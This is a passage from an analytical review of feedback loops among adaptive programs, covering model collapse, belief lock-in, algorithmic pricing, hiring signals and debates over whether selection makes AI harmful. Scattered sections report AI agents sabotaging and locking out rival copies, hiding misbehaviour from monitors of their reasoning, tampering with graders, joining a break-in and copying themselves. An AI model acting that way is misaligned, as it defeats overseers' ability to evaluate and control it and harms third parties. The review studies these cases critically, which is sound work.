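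Chance is enough to start the loss of rare phrases when models train on model output. If a phrase appears in one sentence out of a thousand, a sample of a thousand sentences will miss it 37 per cent of the time, and a model trained on that sample that reproduces only what it has seen will never use the phrase. Rare strategies disappear from finite populations in the same way, through drift. Hardt calculates that a model with unlimited data and a perfect fit could train on its own output for ever without changing, so the loop does harm only because real samples are finite and real training is imperfect.

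The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers don't throw away their human data. Also in 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when each generation's synthetic data was added to the original data instead of replacing it. This is now the usual view. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but says that accumulating real data can mitigate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls anchoring the data in human text the standard remedy. The second paper also says that drawing synthetic data from only a few sources makes a model more fragile.

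Researchers don't yet know how much real data is enough. In Hardt's model, any constant share is enough. If every new training set is 10 per cent real text and 90 per cent output from the latest model, the trained model's distance from the real distribution shrinks by a tenth each round, reaching a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developer instead keeps all the old synthetic text and each round's additions are 10 per cent real, the same improvement takes more than ten billion rounds, because each new batch is a smaller part of the growing pool. Accumulating data therefore protects what a model has already learned from real text, but it also preserves any errors the first model had.

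Other results are less reassuring. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports evidence that small fixed shares of real data are not enough. This does not contradict Hardt's result, which assumes unlimited samples. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Researchers call this collapse, but they also use the word for the much more severe case in which a model gets worse with every generation.

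Most of this work follows one model and its descendants, but Wu and colleagues let many models train on each other's output. They drew an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it, and counted a model as collapsed if its error was much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. A model can avoid collapse without training on natural data, provided that its teachers, or their teachers, learned from some. But a model that does have natural data can still collapse if it also learns from a model that trains only on its own output, because that second model's errors keep growing and it keeps passing them on.

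Few developers would train a model solely on its own output, so the worst case should be rare. The theory is also about statistical models much simpler than language models, and the supporting experiments used small image datasets. Avoiding collapse does not keep models different from each other. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work in which linear models all learned from each other. The models' performance could improve, but they also became more alike.

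The remedies are harder to apply when the text comes from other people's models. *SynthSentry* (2026) lists several, including checking synthetic answers for correctness and adding real data, and notes that each requires the developer to control the loop, know which model produced the text, or have reliable labels. Someone who collects text from the web may meet none of these conditions.

### The lock-in hypothesis

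Keeping human data in the training set helps less if models have already changed what humans write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs from the next round of data. They expect this to reduce the variety of opinion and eventually entrench false beliefs.

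In their mathematical model, many people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which combines everyone's reports. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence twice. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own judgement. With N − 1 people, the group converges to a false value if

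(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, the recycled evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors persist indefinitely. The threshold is again a spectral radius of 1. With 100 people, the radius exceeds 1 when all the weights are slightly above 0.1.

Lock-in looks almost unavoidable in a large population because the AI in this model adds up people's reports without discounting them for the size of the crowd. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the left-hand side would equal λ₂, and false beliefs would persist only if people trusted the AI more than their own judgement. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. Unlike in the stag hunt, nobody in the model gains anything by agreeing with others, and people stay wrong because they are too confident in recycled evidence.

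Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with 100 agents built on GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from an online debating forum, covering four topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Each round, an "authority" built on the same model read all the opinions and announced a combined view, and the agents then updated their opinions. On all four topics the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9, even though opinions on at least one topic had started balanced.

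The agents were almost bound to agree more, because their instructions specified how much to trust the authority and they received no new evidence that might have contradicted the authority. No model was retrained either, so the simulation tests whether such agents conform, and the naming and majority experiments had already suggested that they do.

The usage data are more informative. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured variety by how far apart two random concepts were in the tree. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the variety of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

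The main test was whether the trend in variety bent when the site switched to a newer version of a model, since the newer version would have trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, variety turned downwards at all three switches. A separate analysis of the heaviest 1 per cent of users, which controlled for user identity, time and language, found a decline on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

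Even a real bend would be weak evidence for the loop. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, such as how it answers or what it refuses, and any of these could change what people ask about. The test can't separate those effects from the effect of training on recent human data. It also uses only three dates, and something else may have happened around them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

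### Users who leave

A model can also change its data by changing who uses it. In Saig and Rosenfeld's *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025), a group's share of the users grows when the model predicts well for that group and shrinks when it predicts badly. A group's fitness is therefore the model's accuracy on that group. This fitness is frequency-dependent, meaning that it depends on the groups' shares of the users, because the developer retrains the model on the remaining users.

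Suppose a developer can choose between two models. One is right for 95 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, and the other does the reverse. The developer picks whichever has the higher overall accuracy, so the larger group gets the better predictions and grows until it takes over. The developer would see accuracy rise from 82.5 per cent with equal groups to 95 per cent, mainly because the users who were harder to serve have left. Saig and Rosenfeld prove more generally that if the developer always finds the most accurate model, the process is a potential game whose potential is overall accuracy, and every stable equilibrium has only one group left.

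Real training is less exact, which can let groups coexist. In one experiment, one group was ordinary photographs and the other was their mirror images. A network trained on an equal mix was right 93.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92.6 per cent when trained on one group alone, because each group's data helped with the other's. The equal mix was still unstable. Saig and Rosenfeld stabilised it in simulation by giving the smaller group extra weight in training. When a group's share rose to 60 per cent, they trained as if it were 40 per cent.

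In another experiment, on handwritten digits with some wrong labels, the network memorised the errors in each group's most common digits. Each group did better when the other was well represented, so the mix of groups was stable without intervention. The images in both experiments were real, but the users' decisions to stay or leave were simulated. The model also leaves out where the users go, although they would change a rival service's training data if they moved to it.

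### Competing for audiences

Companies may train their models to win those users. In 2025, Batu El and James Zou trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would choose over a competitor's. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In the election task, vote share rose by 4.9 per cent and disinformation by 22.3 per cent. In the social media task, engagement rose by 7.5 per cent and disinformation by 188.6 per cent. The deception and disinformation increased even though the models were instructed to be truthful.

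These are relative increases, so the largest may start from a low rate, and the audiences were language models, which may not reward the same things as people do. An increase is still plausible, because training rewarded approval and the score did not penalise false claims that the audience believed. The gains in vote share also depend on rivals not improving. Vote shares add up to 100 per cent, so if every candidate trained a model this way, they could not all gain votes, but voters could still receive more disinformation from all of them.

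## Observations of deployed algorithms

Researchers studying deployed algorithms see only one history, and often don't know who used which program. They can't freeze one learner while another adapts, or run the same market a thousand times, as they could in an experiment. They have to rely on comparisons that happen to arise, such as between neighbouring petrol stations when only one has bought new software.

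### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report each price change immediately to a public database, which drivers and rival stations can follow. In 2017, suppliers began to sell these stations pricing software based on machine learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, then changed.

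No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from each station's prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in an article with the same title. They used four measures: how many times a day a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it responded to the price of crude oil, and how strongly it responded to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations qualified, most in the summer of 2017.

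Well-run stations may be more likely both to buy the software and to earn more, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that a head office's support makes adoption cheaper whatever the local conditions. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, with the increase occurring only at stations with local competitors. Better demand forecasts would also benefit stations without rivals, so the difference suggests that the software weakened competition.

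Markets with two stations provide a more direct test. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found no change in margins where only one station had adopted algorithmic pricing. Where both had, margins were 3.2 cents a litre, or about 38 per cent, higher than where neither had. In the final version, they found that margins in markets with two or three stations rose only if all the stations adopted it.

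Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match a price rise. Fast matching makes undercutting less profitable. Suppose two stations split sales of 1,000 litres an hour equally at a margin of 10 cents, so each earns €50 an hour. If one cuts its price by 1 cent and wins every customer, it earns €90 an hour until its rival matches the cut, and then both earn €45. If the rival takes three hours to respond, the first station gains €120, and it takes 24 hours at the lower price to cancel that gain. If the rival takes five minutes, the gain is €3.33 and is cancelled after 40 minutes.

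Speed alone would have raised margins as soon as both stations had the software. The delay fits better with programs that gradually learned not to undercut each other, but simulated learners usually need much longer. A year of hourly price changes is only 8,760 periods, and even Frick's faster learners needed up to 50,000. Deployed programs have a head start because they train on past prices and sales before setting any.

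Competing petrol stations may also share a software supplier. According to Harrington (2024), many German stations used software from one outside company, a2i Systems. If rivals used the same program, it could have learned from all their data, or coordinated their prices without having to learn to punish price cuts. Clark and Ershov point out that nobody outside the industry knows which stations use which program, and they recommend that competition authorities find out.

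The method has weaknesses. The study identified adopters partly by how fast they responded, so their faster responses are partly built into the result, though this doesn't explain why they matched only price cuts. A head office that promotes new software may change its pricing policy in other ways at the same time. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, rated an early version of the study as only "weak positive" evidence. I think the study shows fairly convincingly that margins rose when local rivals all changed how they set prices, but provides weaker evidence that their programs learned to collude.

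### The noon rule

German fuel prices had still not settled by 2026. Stations undercut each other in small steps until one raised its price sharply and the others followed, and then the undercutting began again. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) report in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* that these cycles had increased from one a day to seven or eight, with more than 20 price changes a day. The average margin can therefore stay steady while prices keep changing.

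On 1 April 2026, during an energy crisis that followed the outbreak of the Iran war, Germany limited fuel stations to one price increase a day, at noon, but still let them cut prices at any time. Jung and colleagues compared the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while margins on diesel showed no clear change. The effect faded over time.

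One possible reason is that a station that sets its noon price too low can't raise it until the next day, so starting high is safer. But the rule applied to every station at once, which left no comparison group, and the war was disrupting fuel markets at the same time.

The government's first review of the 12 o'clock rule for petrol stations found that they now changed prices six or seven times a day and that fuel had probably not become cheaper, according to Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel*. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reported that by September the question of whether to abolish the rule had reached the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament. Because the rule changed the conditions under which stations compete, we can't tell from current margins whether the effect of the pricing software lasted.

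### Job applications

Written applications can help employers choose between workers if good applications cost able workers less to write. Suppose a proposal tailored to the job raises a worker's expected earnings by $5. Writing one takes an able worker time worth $3 and a less able worker time worth $8, so only able workers write them, and employers have reason to pay more for people who do. If software reduces the cost to a few cents for everyone, all workers send tailored proposals. Employers can then no longer use the proposals to tell workers apart, and the $5 reward disappears.

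Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short online jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted its job, and the site's click records to measure how long workers spent on their applications.

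| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average length of a proposal | 89 words | 111 words |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average winning bid | $113 | $108 |

Before ChatGPT was released, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Higher scores went with more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After its release, employers valued high scores much less, and the scores no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that workers spent less time on tended to score higher.

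That last result is the best evidence for the mechanism because it links the lost signal to the software. The before-and-after comparison is weaker because applications per job more than doubled, more applicants were new to the site, and language models may have changed which jobs employers posted.

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted a model to the earlier data and simulated the same market without informative proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tended to charge more, and once they could no longer show their ability, they lost jobs to cheaper workers. Wages fell by 5 per cent, but employers were about as well off as before because the lower wages offset the decline in workers' ability.

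These hiring figures are predictions from the model, since nobody observed the workers' ability directly. The average winning bid on the real site also fell by nearly 5 per cent, but so did the average of all bids. And the lowest bidder won only 16 per cent of the jobs that employers awarded, down from 24 per cent, so employers were clearly not choosing on price alone. (With twice as many applicants, the lowest bidder would also win less often by chance.)

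The market changed because workers adopted new software and employers then changed how they read proposals. It is unclear whether the market settled, because Galdin and Silbert scored the later proposals only for jobs posted from late March 2024 onwards. Employers could come to rely on other signals, such as past reviews. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which also uses data from Freelancer, finds that cover letters became less informative and suggests that the damage could be greater in markets with fewer other signals.

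### Web crawlers

AI developers collect training text with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. The developer gains from each page while the site's owner pays for the traffic, so the incentives resemble those of a shared pasture. Willis and colleagues cite a case in which competing crawlers sent small code-hosting sites so many requests that some went offline, though nobody intended an attack. These sites are especially vulnerable because they can have a separate page for every past version of every file.

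The traditional defence against crawlers is a file called robots.txt, which lists pages they should avoid but can't force them to comply. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, the founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, complained that crawlers ignored the file and spread their requests over tens of thousands of internet addresses, so blocking individual addresses achieved little.

Other site owners installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before the page loads. A person hardly notices a one-second puzzle. A crawler solving one for each of a million pages would need about 278 extra hours of processor time, but at a few cents an hour this would cost only around ten dollars. In August 2025 Codeberg, another code host, reported that crawlers had begun to solve the puzzles.

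These reports describe an arms race that had not settled, but they come from the affected site owners and include no controlled comparison. An owner sees only the requests, so when puzzle-solving traffic appears, the owner can't tell whether a developer changed an old crawler to get past the defence or a new crawler arrived that could already run such puzzles. In either case, the adaptation probably came from people rewriting software, since crawlers don't normally learn by themselves.

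### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply within minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, but it recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

The US market regulators' report, published that September, focused on one fund company's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded about 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. A rule based on volume counts all 27,000 contracts as demand, so at 9 per cent it calls for selling another 2,430. The exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began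 to recover.

The exchange disputed the emphasis on this program, whose sales were less than 9 per cent of the volume while it ran. The program sold more than half of its contracts after the price had begun to recover, so its selling alone can't have caused the fall. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues studied records of individual accounts and concluded that high-speed traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. He pleaded guilty, but his share of the blame is also still disputed because he had switched off his main program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall.

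The crash shows that programs can change each other's environment without learning anything. The trading programs reacted to one another within seconds, probably under fixed rules. The low prices did not last, and regulators later introduced automatic pauses for individual shares.

### Markets and forums for AI agents

Language models now also act as agents that trade, post messages and work on shared computers. Records of how they affect each other outside experiments are still limited. Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had about 1.5 million registered accounts. The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned these accounts and that people could post as if they were agents. Apparent influence between agents may therefore have been the result of their owners' instructions.

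The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real cases in which agents influenced each other. In one, an agent used methods that other agents had suggested for breaking into software. The foundation had no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the group. It also thinks the agents may have been easier to influence because they were already misbehaving, so the incidents don't show how a well-behaved agent would respond to the same suggestions.

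Project Deal falls between an experiment and a real market. Anthropic gave 69 of its employees $100 each and had AI agents trade goods for them. Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves* reports 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total. The company honoured the trades from one version of the market and ran three others for research. One round of trading among colleagues doesn't show what would happen if owners kept replacing the agents that bargained badly.

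Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains much more detail, but its results come from staged experiments. In one experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that retried their submissions up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

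The agents may have flooded the system without adapting to each other. Copies of one model often make the same choice independently. In another experiment, for example, 18 of 30 agents gave a new code branch the same name. If all the agents start with the same aggressive plan, the system can fail immediately. Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different histories and developers.

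Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, without knowing about the others. They began to undo each other's work, shut down each other's processes and disguise their own. Anthropic ran the test 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or did not settle within four hours. The experiment shows that the same conflict can end differently with different models, but it does not measure how often such conflicts occur in real use.

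### Why field data seldom identify an equilibrium

To show that agents are at a Nash equilibrium, one has to know what each would have earned by switching strategy while the others did not, but field data record only what the agents did. The German price database doesn't include litres sold, for example, so it can't show whether a station would have profited from a longer price war or a different pattern of cuts. The higher margins could reflect a lock-in supported by punishment, programs that had stopped learning, or software shared between rivals.

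High prices could also be temporary. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) models two firms that care only about current profit and estimate demand from past data. Their prices approach the competitive level in the long run, but along the way both firms repeatedly drift up to collusive prices and then cut them. An observer could mistake the cuts for punishment, or could infer a stable cartel after seeing only the high prices.

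Researchers often deal with this problem by assuming an equilibrium. Galdin and Silbert assume that workers and employers in the job market before ChatGPT were responding optimally to each other, and use that assumption to infer workers' ability from their bids and effort. They did not fit their model to the later data because they thought the old equilibrium had broken down. Their figures are therefore only as reliable as the equilibrium assumption, which the data can't fully test.

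Investigators could study deployed programs better if they had access to the software. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. An authority could hold one program fixed and calculate the best strategy against it, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did with Q-learners. It would still need a good estimate of customer demand, and it would have to repeat the test if the program kept learning after release.

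## Arguments about AI systems under selection

People still train, test and switch off the programs in the experiments and field records. Researchers disagree about whether selection will make more capable or more independent systems harmful, and the answer depends largely on who sets the payoffs.

### Programs built for a fixed world

Developers usually train a language model on existing text, adjust it against a frozen scoring model and test it on fixed questions. None of these changes in response to what the model does, but people, firms and other programs do. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that AI built this way will keep failing among other agents however capable it becomes. They imagine booking programs that reserve restaurant tables their users may not need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and some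 tables stay empty even though the restaurants are fully booked.

They define endogenous non-stationarity as a change in a program's environment or score caused by other agents adapting to the program's deployment. The train–test–deploy gap is the program's performance on historical data minus its performance once the other agents have responded. They call a program self-undermining if a small change that improves its historical performance worsens its deployed performance.

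For example, a retailer's buying program might learn from old records that suppliers always accept its demands for a discount. If they all kept accepting, a discount of d per cent would save the retailer £d on every £100 of orders. But if a share d/40 of them stop selling to the retailer, it saves only £d × (1 − d/40).

| Discount demanded | Saving predicted from old records | Saving after suppliers respond |
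|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 | £7.50 |
| 20% | £20 | £10 |
| 30% | £30 | £7.50 |

The predicted and real savings differ at every discount, but the program is self-defeating only above 20 per cent, where asking for a larger discount raises the predicted saving and lowers the real one.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that self-undermining follows if the others' responses are strong enough and harm the program's owner. They assume strong responses, so the proof doesn't show that more capable programs provoke them. They also assume harm to the owner, which excludes one of their own examples, pricing programs that learn to keep prices high. These programs raise each other's profits, so the responses help the owners and hurt the customers. This failure may be harder to correct, because a firm with high profits has no reason to change its program, unlike a retailer that loses suppliers.

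### Adaptation as a prediction problem

Trivedi and colleagues argue that no past data can show how people will respond to a system that nobody has yet deployed at scale. This is their reply to the objection that a capable enough program could predict how other agents will adapt, for example by learning how suppliers react and asking for 20 per cent. Other agents may also adapt to the prediction itself, and their behaviour can combine in too many ways to model. A program that models the other agents' models of it must stop at some level, where it treats them as fixed again.

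The regress is less of an obstacle than it seems, because forecasters can allow for the effect of their own forecasts. If a forecast of f cars on a road keeps some drivers away, so that 1,000 − f/2 arrive, then a forecast of 667 will be correct. But the forecaster has to know how drivers respond, which data from before the first forecast can't show. If there are several equilibria, the forecaster also has to know which one the drivers will reach. The lack of precedent is therefore the stronger part of the reply, though it becomes weaker as developers repeatedly release similar systems and record what happens.

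Trivedi and colleagues add that greater capability makes the problem worse, because capable agents exploit regularities more aggressively. They cite language models that retaliate unforgivingly in repeated games and hide-and-seek players that found flaws in their simulator. Neither example shows that the problem grows with capability. Anthropic did compare several models in a staged conflict over shared code, and the newer one reached a truce far more often than the older ones. This result suggests the opposite trend, though one experiment can't establish it.

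They also reply, on political grounds, that even a program that predicted every response correctly would be imposing an outcome on people who had no chance to contest it or contribute what they know. People who consider an arrangement illegitimate may resist it or leave, which would make it unstable as well as unfair.

### Systems trained among adaptive partners

The main premise of Trivedi and colleagues, that a program learns in a fixed world, is false for programs that learn by self-play. They set chess aside because self-play "eventually exhausts the game tree". But self-play did not exhaust Go's game tree, since KataGo, which learned by self-play, lost to adversaries trained against a fixed copy of it.

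A similar gap can therefore exist between the partners a program has in training and those it has later. The laser-tag programs and the price-setting Q-learners both showed this gap when paired with unfamiliar partners, and training against a population narrowed it for the laser-tag programs. The argument thus applies to such systems only to the extent that their later partners behave differently from their training partners.

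Training among adaptive partners also doesn't protect third parties. A pricing model trained with a partner that played Tit-for-Tat learned to keep prices high at customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues recommend dynamic evaluation, in which the test partners adapt to the program under test. Evaluators would have to decide how the partners learn, how far ahead they reason, what kind of equilibrium the score describes and how to compare separate runs. They would also have to decide whose payoffs to count, because a cartel would score highest on a test that counted only sellers' profits.

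### Competition and selfishness

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that selection will favour selfish AI. One premise is that competition between companies and between armed forces will weaken human control over which systems spread. The other is that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Behaviour is selfish in this sense if it spreads an agent's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that only has to avoid getting caught, so a firm that uses the law-abiding agent may lose business to its rivals.

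The stricter agent earns more if the expected fine is large enough, so whether it loses depends on the payoffs. The premise about selfishness is therefore too general. In repeated games with known partners, selection often removed exploitative language-model strategies. There is better support for the weaker claim that competition can produce harmful traits, selfish or not, that nobody selected for. In the market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the arithmetic agents became inaccurate although nothing rewarded errors.

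### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI" in the journal *PNAS*. In their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, systems copy themselves in an open environment, and success means surviving and spreading. They say that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple programs.

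*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that breeding AI isn't safe. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk yield, which left the animals as easy to control as before, while developers select AI for intelligence, which could help it escape control. It also warns that imperfect control selects most strongly for the ability to escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

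Sweeps that remove copies of a program can quickly select for copies that hide. If 1,000 of a million copies can hide, and each sweep removes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of those that can hide, about 350 copies remain after two sweeps, and about 71 per cent of them can hide. The sweeps have selected for hiding but have also nearly eliminated the program. Control fails if the copies that can hide more than double between sweeps, because their number then grows despite the removals.

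### The domestication reply

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea that processes can be more or less Darwinian, and argue that selection becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct it. Developers and customers want obedient and helpful systems, so AI evolution resembles domestication. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, and argues that the main danger is sycophancy, where a model pleases its users by confirming unrealistic beliefs. Boudry and Friederich concede in their abstract, quoted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that systems which "go feral" and reproduce without supervision could gravely endanger people.

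Müller and colleagues object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify an openly released model, and platforms may select for engagement or for evading filters even if its developer selected for docility. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of people with different tastes bred dogs and crops too, and that if someone breeds a model to be addictive, the harm, as with cigarettes, comes from that person's aims and not from blind evolution.

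That reply treats each breeder's aims as given, but competing developers can't choose their selection criteria freely. If users prefer flattery, a developer that selects for candour may lose them to a rival that doesn't. The developers then face a social dilemma of their own and may end up with a harmful result that none of them wanted, even if the process counts as domestication.

Another dispute is whether developers can rely on behaviour when selecting AI systems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers of complex systems can test only behaviour, which may not reveal rare catastrophic failures. A system that fails once in 10,000 tasks will get through a test of 1,000 tasks without failing about 90 per cent of the time, but it will fail about 100 times a day if it performs a million tasks daily. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders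 selected dogs by their behaviour for millennia without knowing genetics.

Unlike a dog, a model may learn which misbehaviour its developers can detect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which penalising models for misbehaviour in their written reasoning led them to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. This also weakens Boudry's claim that laboratories select against deception by retraining models that show it, because such retraining may remove only the deception that testers notice. Boudry argues more convincingly that a deployed model gains nothing from deceiving someone unless success affects which models people copy or keep, so occasional deception is not evidence of an evolved drive.

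The two sides also disagree about how close an ecosystem is. Müller and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without being told to, or by exploiting security flaws. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but say it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry expects defenders to keep up with feral AI as they have with computer viruses, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. The comparison with parasites is weak, because hosts that parasites wiped out are no longer here to count. A parasite also needs its host, whereas an AI system that competed with people for electricity might not need people.

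Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking a system for five properties: creating new instances by itself, passing on prompts or code, producing variants, being under selection, and having access to outside resources. Pilgrim and colleagues' market had inheritance, variation and selection, but its agents could neither copy themselves nor reach outside resources, so it was a breeder scenario. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, as do Müller and colleagues. They differ more over precaution. Müller and colleagues want regulation based on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry warns that excessive caution can also do harm, and blames excessive caution about nuclear power for premature deaths and about genetically modified rice for blindness and stunted growth.

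### When dependence favours helpful AI

Lo and Zhao built a model of when selection favours AI that benefits people. A lineage is a set of copies that share a policy. A share f of them help people, at a cost of a fraction c of their resources. In most periods, helping slows the lineage's growth. But with probability p, a failure hits every copy at once, and people restore copies that helped with probability s and the others with probability 1 − s. If people give no other reward, the lineage grows fastest in the long run at

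f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or at zero if this is negative, where a is the lineage's ability to restore itself relative to people's ability to restore it.

With p = 0.02 and c = 0.1, selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of the copies help, if people never misjudge the copies and the lineage can't restore itself. The share falls to about 15 per cent when people's judgements are 95 per cent accurate, and to zero when accuracy is below about 86 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, the share is zero once the lineage can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can. Making people richer in general gives a lineage no advantage, because its rivals benefit equally.

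The partial shares depend on each copy acting independently, so that helping works as insurance for the lineage. But copies of one AI model often make the same choice. If every copy in the lineage did so, the growth formula implies that at 95 per cent accuracy selection would favour no helping at all.

Human judgement is under selection too. Checking which systems have helped takes effort, while everyone shares the benefit, so people may stop checking. The human population prevailed in 52 per cent of one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point. More early failures could save it by slowing the growth of AI until there were enough people to make helping them worthwhile. The percentage depends on the numbers chosen for the model, which also assumes that AI that doesn't help people harms them.

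Stricter control can backfire when evaluation is imperfect, because a very heavy penalty can make faking or evasion more rewarding than genuine compliance. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

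Searching harder doesn't correct a faulty criterion either. In Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members that choose an action equals the chance that the action succeeds. If that chance is 70 per cent but the evaluator aims for a 50 per cent share, testing more variants only makes the lineage reach 50 per cent sooner, and there it grows about 8 per cent less per generation than it could.

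### What success reveals about an agent

Selection theorems are meant to let us infer how an agent works from the fact that it has succeeded. John Wentworth, who proposed the research programme in *Selection Theorems*, gives coherence theorems as an example. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it started with, minus the fees. If selection removes agents that waste resources this way, the survivors should behave as if they had consistent preferences and were maximising expected value. Wentworth thinks the existing theorems don't quite fit real agents, partly because they assume that the environment specifies the possible bets and outcomes in advance.

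Other agents can break that assumption by responding to a policy before it produces any action. Suppose one player proposes how to split £10 in whole pounds, and the other accepts or gets nothing. A proposer who can recognise different responders will offer £1 to someone who accepts anything, and £5 to someone who always refuses less than £5. Turning down a £1 offer loses £1, but a known policy of refusing earns £4 more than accepting anything. If proposers can't recognise the policy, it only loses money.

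A comment under Wentworth's article cites research on learners in such settings, where an agent's payoff depends on both its actions and the probabilities with which it chooses them. James Bell, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a common type of learner can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given the payoffs that policy produces. Such a policy resembles a performatively stable model, and it may not be the best one available. In some cases the learner never settles on a policy.

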